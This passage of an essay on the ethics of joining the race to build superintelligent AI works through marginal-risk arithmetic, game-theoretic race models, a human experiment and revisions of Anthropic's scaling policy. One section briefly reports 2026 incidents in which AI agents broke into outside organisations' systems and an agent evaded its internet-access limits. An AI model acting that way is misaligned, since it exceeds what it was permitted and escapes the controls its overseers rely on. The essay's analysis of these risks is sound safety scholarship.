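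Careful companies can't avoid this problem just by being right about themselves most of the time. Suppose twenty firms consider joining a race between two existing developers, and all twenty-two actually have the same 10% chance of making a safe system. Sixteen of the twenty judge this correctly and stay out. The other four overrate their chance at 30% and join. Although most of the firms judged themselves accurately, every firm that joined wrongly believed it was safer. The first of the four to join would expect to lower the total risk by 3.7 points but would actually raise it by 2.88.

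Saunders proposes requiring a wide margin and having independent people check the reasoning. He says that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't justify a serious risk to others, but that benefits ten times as large perhaps could, if one were confident of not having made a tenfold error. The 30% developer falls well short of this, since it is less than twice as likely to save everyone (8.1%) as to kill people who would otherwise have lived (4.3%). To reach a ratio of ten to one, it would need about a 70% chance of making its system safe, when its rivals have 10%. Saunders doesn't claim that ten is exactly right, and a lower ratio might be enough if the evidence were very good. But nobody has a reliable way to measure a developer's chance of making a safe superintelligence, so a small estimated advantage over a rival may be just a favourable guess.

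Money makes accurate judgement harder. Carlsmith acknowledges that employees who hold shares in an AI company could lose a lot if the company chose safety over profit, especially if it left the race. He is accepting Anthropic's shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for the freedom and security they would bring him and his family. He says he may give them up later. Another Anthropic employee said that the value of his shares hardly affects his judgement, and that he worries more about social pressure and wanting to keep a good job. Others replied that failing to notice a bias is weak evidence of not having one.

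Carlsmith is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. This doubt is sensible, and it weakens the case for a careful competitor, because a less scrupulous rival might also take precautions that cost little. If Anthropic would be no more willing than its rivals to delay a profitable but dangerous system, its advantage in safety may be much smaller than its research record suggests.

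Saunders recommends that a competitor write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop racing, such as having a comfortable lead or finding that its rivals are less dangerous than it thought. It should also keep checking how close its rivals are, so that it doesn't keep racing when none are near. He cites Rotblat as someone he hopes he would have followed. He thinks an AI company could leave the race without dismissing all its staff, by turning from more capable models to making existing ones more reliable.

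Karnofsky, speaking for himself, is less willing to set the conditions in advance. He has said that if he ran a company whose AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. If the AI only *might* be able and inclined to take over, he would first ask what a pause would achieve, especially whether governments and other companies would respond or carry on. This is a natural question for someone who joined to reduce the total risk. But it lets a company keep building a system it believes might kill everyone, on the ground that stopping alone would be futile, and the people with the most to lose by stopping would be the ones answering it.

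## How one more competitor changes a race

The three-developer model assumes that the first two developers behave just as they would have if the third had stayed out. People who say that the others will carry on regardless make the same assumption. But a rival that was always going to race might have gone more slowly, or tested its system for longer, with one fewer competitor behind it. If so, an entrant can raise the risk of catastrophe without ever finishing a system of its own.

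Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, explained why companies might respond in this way in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They believed that many AI companies would prefer to take fewer risks if they could count on the others to do the same. But they also noted that companies that enter a market late often do better than the first, because they can learn from its research, and in such markets nobody gains much by hurrying. AI might also be a race without a finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. In such a race, a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when it is further ahead, so a new competitor matters more if it is close behind.

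### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

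A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, a mediocre team can overtake a good one by dropping its precautions.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss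 balance when

s = μ / (en)

and if that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

When μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams each set their safety level s to 1, and there is no risk of disaster. If a third team joins, all three lower their safety to 2/3, and the risk rises to one in three. A third team that expected the others to keep up their precautions, and planned to match them, would have concluded that joining was harmless. In this model somebody always builds the AI, so an entrant as careful as its rivals adds risk only if the level of care changes. The whole increase of 33 percentage points comes from that change. If a disaster occurs, there is a two in three chance that one of the original two teams caused it.

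This effect fades much more slowly than the one in the toy model, where a tenth developer adds only about 2,900 expected deaths. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same values of μ and e, a tenth team lowers everyone's safety from 22.2% to 20%. If a disaster would kill everyone, those 2.2 percentage points amount to about 180 million expected deaths.

### What the teams know about one another

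The model's results depend on what teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level in equilibrium is x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more care. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, and its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how much care it takes. It can set its safety at Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning wouldn't be worth it.

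These are the risks of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest. Which of the other two conditions is worse depends on enmity and how much skill matters. They didn't simply recommend secrecy, because teams that hide their progress will struggle to trust one another enough to make an agreement.

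The last column matters most for a marginal contributor. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.8 and the runner-up 1.0. The gap is 0.8, so the leader runs a 20% risk of disaster. A new team with a capability of 1.6 cuts the gap to 0.2 and raises the leader's risk to 80%. The newcomer has no chance of winning and will never build anything, yet it adds 60 percentage points of risk. With a capability of 0.9, it would have added none. A company therefore can't infer from its slim chance of winning that it adds little danger. It also has to consider whether the leader would take more risk to stay ahead of it.

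Extra teams can make a race safer. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field makes it more likely that a very capable team wins, and very capable teams don't skimp on safety. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. But such races are fairly safe even without the extra teams.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. Lower enmity can improve safety as much as having fewer teams. In the first example, if e falls from 1 to 0.5, all three teams return to complete safety. This is awkward for a company that joins a race because it thinks a rival's victory would be terrible. If it only fears that the rival's system will go wrong, it needn't have any enmity in the model's sense. But if it would hate to see the rival succeed even with a safe system, that gives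 it a reason to cut corners.

The model assumes that the teams are equally hostile, see the danger equally clearly, and cannot leave. Its most important limit is probably the assumption that every team knows how much risk it is taking and wants to avoid a disaster. A team that thought the danger was imaginary would take no precautions however many competitors it had, so adding another competitor couldn't make it more careless. Karnofsky says that too many of Anthropic's rivals are like this. If he is right, Anthropic's presence reduces their caution less than the model suggests, and its departure would restore less of it.

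### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this general kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

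Only winners, including those who tied, risked losing everything. The probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a player in the 60% group who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize instead of half of it, with a less than 7% risk of losing everything.

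Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task weren't noticeably more likely to play Unsafe.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the rival's last move seemed to matter. In their main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is suggestive, but in the type of analysis they had originally planned, the ratio was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance. They also warn that the figures don't isolate the effect of one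 player's move on the other's.

The title's claim about falling behind has even weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those in front more likely to choose it again.

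Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated the game with a population of players who tend to imitate whoever earns most. With strong imitation, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to always play Unsafe. At 60%, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

The experiment offers modest evidence that people in a race match each other's conduct. If companies do the same, rivals are more likely to cut corners when they see an entrant doing so, and will find it a little easier to be careful when they see it refuse. But the experiment doesn't show what one more competitor does to a race, because every player had exactly one rival. It also left out harm to bystanders, which is the main moral problem with an AI race.

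### The careful entrant again

This puts a condition on the lesser-evil justification for joining. The careful entrant in the toy model, with its 30% chance of making a safe system, lowers the total risk from 86.4% to 82.7% only if its two rivals stay at 10%. Suppose that they hurry because of the new competition, and that their chance falls to r. The total risk is then

(99.2% / 3) × (2(1 − r) + 0.7)

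which is back at 86.4% when r is about 4.4%. If the rivals' chance falls below that, the careful company has made the race more dangerous by joining it.

A company might reasonably doubt that its arrival would cut its rivals' chance of making a safe system from 10% to 4.4%. But the entrant is under the same pressure as its rivals. If everyone's chance falls in the same proportion, a relative drop of 23% is enough to cancel the benefit of its entry. The rivals would then be at 7.7% and the entrant at 23%, still three times its rivals' chance. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know nothing about their capabilities and aren't already completely safe, the arrival of a third team cuts everyone's safety by a third. A cut of that size here would put the total risk at 88.2%, 1.8 points higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Combining two simplified models proves nothing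 about real companies, but it shows how easily a careful company's entry can go from reducing the total risk to increasing it.

It can also change in the entrant's favour. If its example or its published research raised the rivals' chance from 10% to 15%, the total risk would fall to 79.4%, and the benefit of entry would nearly double. Karnofsky hopes for this effect, but it may be weaker than the competitive pressure, partly because a company puts pressure on its rivals just by being close behind them, whereas they have to decide to copy its safety measures, and will probably copy only the cheap ones.

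If a company can foresee that its rivals will respond to it by cutting corners, any estimate of the risk it adds should include the risk from their response, even though the rivals are responsible for it too. Similarly, if two drivers race each other down a residential street and one hits a child, the other can hardly say that the first driver's speed had nothing to do with him, because he knew that his own speed was pushing the first driver to go faster.

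### Whether rivals would race whatever one did

*Against racing to AGI* denies that any rival will race regardless of what others do. It argues that restraint makes a rival substantially less likely to race, for two reasons. First, a country that races convinces others that they must race to avoid domination, and a country that holds back removes some of that fear. Second, a country that holds back can also discourage a rival in other ways, such as offering an agreement with inspections or threatening sanctions.

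The paper models the choice as a game between two powers. The table shows one power's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then after the paper's revisions.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, revised to 5 | 0 in both |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

On the supporters' figures, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The paper lowers the payoff for mutual racing to account for the danger of catastrophe, and lowers the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. It also raises the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own. In the revised game, each side does best by doing whatever the other does. If a country's choice doesn't affect its rival's, it should hold back when the chance that its rival will also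 hold back is above one in three.

If a competitor's choice does affect its rival's, restraint can make sense even in the original game. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the competitor races, but will hold back with probability q if the competitor holds back. Racing is then worth 2 on the supporters' figures and holding back is worth 3q, so holding back is better if q is above two thirds. On the revised figures, q only has to be above one fifth. These thresholds depend on the exact numbers, which the paper warns against giving much weight. But the reasoning holds more generally, because racing is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma only if each side takes the other's choice as given.

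*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless. It calls that condition unrealistic, partly because governments in 2025 were still investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models were available for anyone to download. This evidence is about governments, and companies were already competing hard. A country that holds back makes its rival less afraid, but a company that withdraws also leaves its customers and staff for its rivals to pick up. Those rivals might then go more slowly because nobody is close behind, or faster because they have more money, and the paper's argument gives no way to tell which.

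### An excuse that helps to make itself true

When a company says it must race because its rivals will, its rivals may be saying the same about it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* calls this rationale "perversely self-fulfilling". The paper also advises scepticism about lesser-evil arguments in general, because people have often used the good of their own group to justify atrocities against outsiders.

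A circular excuse can be true. Each of the two drivers may be right that the other won't slow down first, even though neither would be speeding if he were alone. But the company can't present the race as something that merely happens to it, because it is part of the reason its prediction is correct. It therefore can't treat the prediction as settled until it has tried to change the others' minds, for instance by publicly offering to slow down if they do. The toy model's careful entrant could hardly claim to have no alternative if it had never made such an offer.

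Outsiders can also add to the problem. Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit. They don't think this is accurate, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Executives who constantly hear that no competitor would give up an advantage have less reason to try giving one up themselves.

Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests a justification for the special burden that *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* places on the leader. A leader who is comfortably ahead can take more care without losing. A follower who slows down alone may change nothing, because the leader will still be responding to whoever is now second. So if "they would race anyway" excuses anyone, it is more likely to excuse a company in the middle of the field than the leader.

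### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

A company might accept that it can't influence its rivals and still think that its choice is correlated with theirs. Several companies have similar founders who read the same research and face the same incentives, so if one company concludes that it should join the race, others probably will too. The company could therefore ask which policy would be best for all companies in its position, rather than what its own entry would add.

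One version of this idea treats the choice as evidence. If two copies of the same computer program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, neither affects the other, but they will make the same choice. One program's cooperation is therefore evidence that its copy will cooperate too. Evidential decision theorists think this is a good reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists disagree, because each program does better by defecting, whatever its copy does. Companies are much less alike than two copies of a program, so even on the evidential view their reason to cooperate would be weaker.

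We don't need to settle that dispute to assess a policy, because a rule can be bad for a whole group to follow even if no member's choice is evidence about the others' choices. If twenty companies follow the rule "join if you believe you are more careful than your rivals", it selects the ones that overrate themselves, even though the rule looks harmless when one company applies it. However, Glover's objection to asking "what if everyone did that?" still applies, because a company deciding whether to join has rivals that won't follow the rule.

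This is essentially Carlsmith's reply. He thinks some competitors will continue regardless. The companies that tend to make the same choice are mostly the ones that worry about the danger, so if they all stay out, they leave the race to those that don't worry. Suppose that three careful developers, each with a 30% chance of making a safe system, are racing against two careless ones, each with a 10% chance, and that all five have the usual 80% chance of success. The total risk is 78%. If the three careful developers withdraw together, it rises to 86.4%. Here, considering the effect of the whole group's choice gives each careful company a stronger reason to stay in the race.

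But this calculation again assumes that the careless companies wouldn't change their behavior. With three fewer competitors, they might take more time. If their chance of making a safe system rose from 10% to about 19%, the withdrawal would do no harm. In the equilibrium for teams that know nothing about their capabilities, going from five teams to two multiplies the safety level by two and a half, up to the limit of complete safety. In this example, that would raise the careless companies' chance to 25% and lower the total risk to 72%. Carlsmith may well be right that some competitors will continue whatever the others do, but they might proceed more carefully if others withdrew.

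### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In 2026, two leading developers paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. It paused again in September when an agent evaded the limits on its internet access. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, announced in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

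These pauses are evidence that competitors in a race will sometimes slow down. They are poor evidence that one company's restraint leads another to slow down, because each company was responding to its own accidents. Neither company left the race, and the two were similar and responded to similar problems in similar ways, as one would expect if their choices are correlated.

A better test came in September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for anyone else to agree. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

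Askell and colleagues' conditions for cooperation help to explain why OpenAI might match this particular step. They think companies are more likely to cooperate when

- they trust one another
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much
- a company that exploits the others' cooperation doesn't gain much
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates

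Giving evaluators access meets the third and fourth conditions fairly well, because a company can do it and keep competing, while leaving the race does very badly on both. OpenAI's pledge therefore fits Karnofsky's view that measures spread from one company to another if companies can adopt them without giving up much, although matching a pledge is easier than keeping it. OpenAI made its pledge in response to a competitor that had stayed in the race.

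Nobody has yet seen how rivals respond when a leading developer withdraws for good, so a company that says its rivals would carry on exactly as before, or would withdraw too, is guessing. A careful entrant has little room for error, because the whole benefit of its joining disappears if its entry makes everyone in the race about a quarter less likely to build a safe system.

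## Firms and the test of marginal risk

At least one leading developer has written its guess about its rivals into company policy. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk from its AI models, and it had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Anthropic first treated the possibility that other developers might be less careful as a reason to relax the rules in an emergency, and later as a reason to have looser rules.

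### From an emergency exception to the general rule

The first version had roughly the form of a strict duty. Anthropic set out levels of capability, listed the safeguards each level required, and committed to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready in time. There was a narrow exception concerning competitors, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic would have needed something close to a lesser-evil justification to use that exception.

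The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection. It would also have to press the US government to act. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and no catastrophe had to be imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

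Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic repeats its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The company describes a collective action problem, in which total risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

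The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections and expects to meet its recommendation for the industry. For models that could automate AI research, where it expects the most danger, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for these models includes ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its internal work and externally reviewed reports, but it doesn't guarantee that these measures will meet the recommendation.

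Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could relax if its rivals were careless. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic must strengthen only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This also shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax its safeguards. Now it doesn't have to strengthen them to match its rivals until there is strong evidence that those rivals are careful.

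### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
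| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, where a marginal contributor is most likely to say that stopping would be useless. In the second situation, *all* the relevant competitors must be careful, so a single reckless one releases Anthropic from the commitment. The first commitment ends when somebody catches up, so a newcomer could free Anthropic from its obligation to wait, much as a strong runner-up makes the leader less careful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

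The second commitment can also leave two careless companies as they are. If both adopt it, neither has evidence that the other is careful, so neither has to change. Had both already been careful, each would have that evidence and would have to stay careful. Parfit's conditional agreement avoids this difficulty because the parties can exchange promises before any of them changes its conduct.

Anthropic has also made its definition of a highly capable model stricter. In April, a model could qualify if AI doubled the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help. By July, progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress the company had seen without such help. There may be good scientific reasons for this change, but it means the first two commitments apply to fewer models.

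### Two meanings of marginal risk

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly on the basis of such an argument, it must publish four further things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
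- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This partly meets Saunders's recommendation for independent checking, though the people at risk still have no say.

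The four requirements don't include an estimate of how the total risk would change if Anthropic stopped. The toy model of three developers defines marginal risk as that change, and a comparison with competitors can't replace it. A company can be safer than every rival and still add a great deal of risk. It can also add almost none despite being more dangerous than its rivals, if they would cause the same disaster without it. The word "unavoidably" is also accurate only if the risk from other developers doesn't depend on what Anthropic does. If rivals hurry because Anthropic is close behind them, Anthropic could help to avoid part of the risk they pose.

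The policy does, however, require Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks that it adds little to the total risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes several arguments about absolute risk, including that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low. The company needs to cite the risk from its rivals only when it has no sound argument of this kind that its own system is safe enough.

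### What other developers wrote

Three other large developers had already allowed for similar reasoning in their 2025 frameworks. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The second condition is closer than Anthropic's requirements to a test of what difference the company makes. The last condition limits a race to the bottom, because the least careful developer can't use the exception to lower its safeguards further.

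Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on what the others did. In the same month, Meta said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic attacks and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. A model that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere doesn't meet that description, so after one company releases a dangerous model, a similar model from another company could be acceptable under Meta's test.

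### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defends it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026). In 2023, he helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, develop the idea of such policies. He says they were never mainly meant to make careful companies stop while others carried on. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue in some such cases if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

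Karnofsky's main argument against promising to stop alone concerns what he calls the grey zone, when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but nobody can yet show that it is high. This period can be long, and he thinks a company that paused during it would look alarmist. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

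This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade governments, but it doesn't show that the company is permitted to continue. Like the llama's owner, a company that can't show that the risk is low has a reason to hold back, whether or not a pause would persuade anyone.

Karnofsky's second argument is that it is easier for a firm to report a risk frankly when the report doesn't shut down its business. He saw no realistic way for Anthropic to protect its models from the most capable states in time, so under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause for years. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that the models weren't that capable or that the safeguards were good enough. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

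Any strict duty that a company enforces against itself will create this pressure, but people usually deal with such conflicts of interest by letting someone else judge. If athletes had to report their own drug use and ban themselves, the obvious remedy would be independent testing, and few people would suggest dropping the ban. Karnofsky wants more outside review and agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies, but he thinks that good reviewers are hard to find and that committing to outside review too early could go badly.

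Karnofsky expects some rivals to welcome a pause by a leading company, but he accepts that it might be right for a company to pause alone in some future circumstances, even for reasons unrelated to the consequences. He doesn't trust himself to describe those circumstances well enough to commit to pausing in them. This leaves open whether Anthropic would have a duty to stop if they arose, since a person can have a duty without having promised to fulfil it.

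### GovAI's assessment and the broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They write that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that it added little risk even when that was false. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also value the new reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses internally, and note that Anthropic hasn't weakened any existing safeguard.

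The third option keeps some of the second one's faults. Anthropic can still defend going ahead by arguing that it adds little risk, so it has a reason to make that argument even when it isn't true. Approval by the board and the trust is the main protection against this.

Williams and Freund also worry that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and that admitting such a risk in a report will alarm people less than a pause would. They add that other companies may weaken their own promises without copying the new reports, and that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. They suggest cheap measures it could have promised regardless of its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

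The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first issue is trust, because Anthropic has abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, he says that many people relied on those promises when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that its commitments were binding.

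If Mowshowitz is right, the promise gives Anthropic a reason to stop that doesn't depend on how stopping would affect the total risk. Someone who promises not to sell a dangerous chemical wrongs the people who trusted him if he sells it, even if the shop next door sells the same thing. But this reason applies only to companies that made such a promise, so it can't be the whole basis for a duty to stay out of the race. It would be perverse if a company could avoid the duty by never promising anything.

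### Small steps and shared excuses

Some critics reject the whole practice of judging a developer by its marginal risk. One compares the developer to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless wouldn't make this acceptable. The critic concludes that AI companies are asking for an excuse that isn't accepted in other dangerous fields.

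The example doesn't quite show this, because the laboratory's marginal risk is large. With two such laboratories, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points. It would fail a test of marginal risk if that risk were estimated properly. The example does refute the looser idea that a risk is acceptable if others are imposing a similar one, and Anthropic's definition doesn't clearly exclude that idea.

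Some safety rules use comparisons. American regulators clear many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. But the regulators decide whether the comparison holds, and they can remove both devices from the market. An AI company that compares itself with a rival decides this for itself, and the rival may never have shown anyone that its system was safe.

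The critic's better objection is that a company can pass a test of marginal risk by taking small steps. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the existing risk. Two companies that each release four models a year could add 20 points in five years without breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. The problem gets worse with more companies. If ten companies may each add one point a month, the total can rise by ten points a month. A limit on total risk, measured from a fixed baseline, would prevent this, but the companies would have to agree on how to divide it.

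### Whether a large developer is marginal

The marginal contributors in philosophical examples, such as voters and shoppers, mostly act once or in small ways, and nobody is watching them. A leading AI developer is one of only a few, and its decisions are public news. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first one, and these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that helped shape its industry's rules can't assume that its rivals will ignore what it does next.

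Anthropic relies on this influence when it says it will promote its recommendations partly by setting an example. It could consistently believe that others will copy safeguards that require little sacrifice but not a pause that requires a lot. But if its first policy led other companies to raise their standards, its third may lead some to lower them, and Anthropic should count that risk too.

Unlike a voter, a developer can also learn by acting repeatedly. It can slow down for a month, see how its rivals respond, and speed up again if they take advantage. This makes it harder to excuse a developer's certainty about what its rivals would do, because it could test its prediction while giving up far less than it would by leaving the race. It can also lobby, publish its findings, and say in advance what it would do if others slowed down. It pays for this with profits from the race, so racing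 increases its power to change the conditions it cites as an excuse.

None of this proves that any particular company is decisive, since its rivals might well carry on even after it had lobbied, warned the public and paused. But a company can't excuse itself as too small to make a difference if it attracts investors by telling them how much it matters.

### Whether a company can owe a strict duty

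Anthropic seems to meet Lawford-Smith's condition for group obligations, since it has a procedure for making decisions. Its experts draft a report on the risks, named officials decide whether to go ahead, and staff can report breaches of the policy. This is a reason to think a company can have moral duties even if it has no conscience.

Perhaps the duty belongs to those officials and not to the company. But a company's decision can differ from what most of its decision makers want. Suppose three directors may approve a release only if the safeguards work and a rival would soon release something just as dangerous.

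| | Do the safeguards work? | Would a rival release it anyway? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the release itself, they reject it by two votes to one. If they vote on the two conditions separately, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company goes ahead even though most of its directors think it shouldn't. The second and third directors can each say they opposed the release. It makes sense to hold the company responsible as well as its directors, since otherwise its choice of procedure could leave nobody fully answerable.

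A company also lacks some of the excuses that people have. Glover's scientist might take the weapons job because he has a large family to feed, and the runner in Budolfson's stampede would die if he stopped. When a company closes, its staff, investors and customers bear the losses. Engineers at a leading AI company can presumably find other work more easily than George could. Investors, unlike most of the people endangered by the race, chose to take their risk. Executives may have promised their investors to seek a profit, but that promise can't make it permissible to endanger other people.

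The loss to customers is more serious, because a hospital might come to depend on an AI system. But a company can keep serving existing customers without building a more dangerous model. Anthropic's policy treats the benefits of existing products and new models as separate, and a company shouldn't use the value of its current products to justify the risk from the next one.

The cost of leaving also depends on what a company did earlier. A company that borrows heavily, signs long contracts and promises rapid growth makes stopping ruinous. If it knew from the start that it might have to stop, it can't cite those costs to weaken its duty, any more than a builder can ignore a safety inspection because he has already sold the flats. It should have kept enough money and freedom to leave.

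Anthropic says it is concerned about losing safety research, not profit. This is a more serious concern because losing the research could leave everyone in greater danger. But the argument is part of the careful entrant's lesser-evil defence and has to meet the same conditions. A company that uses it should say which research couldn't continue with weaker models, at a university, or in partnership with another developer.

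### Four things the duty could require

A duty to abstain could require very different things of a company. The table lists four versions and shows how far the four developers have accepted them in their frameworks.

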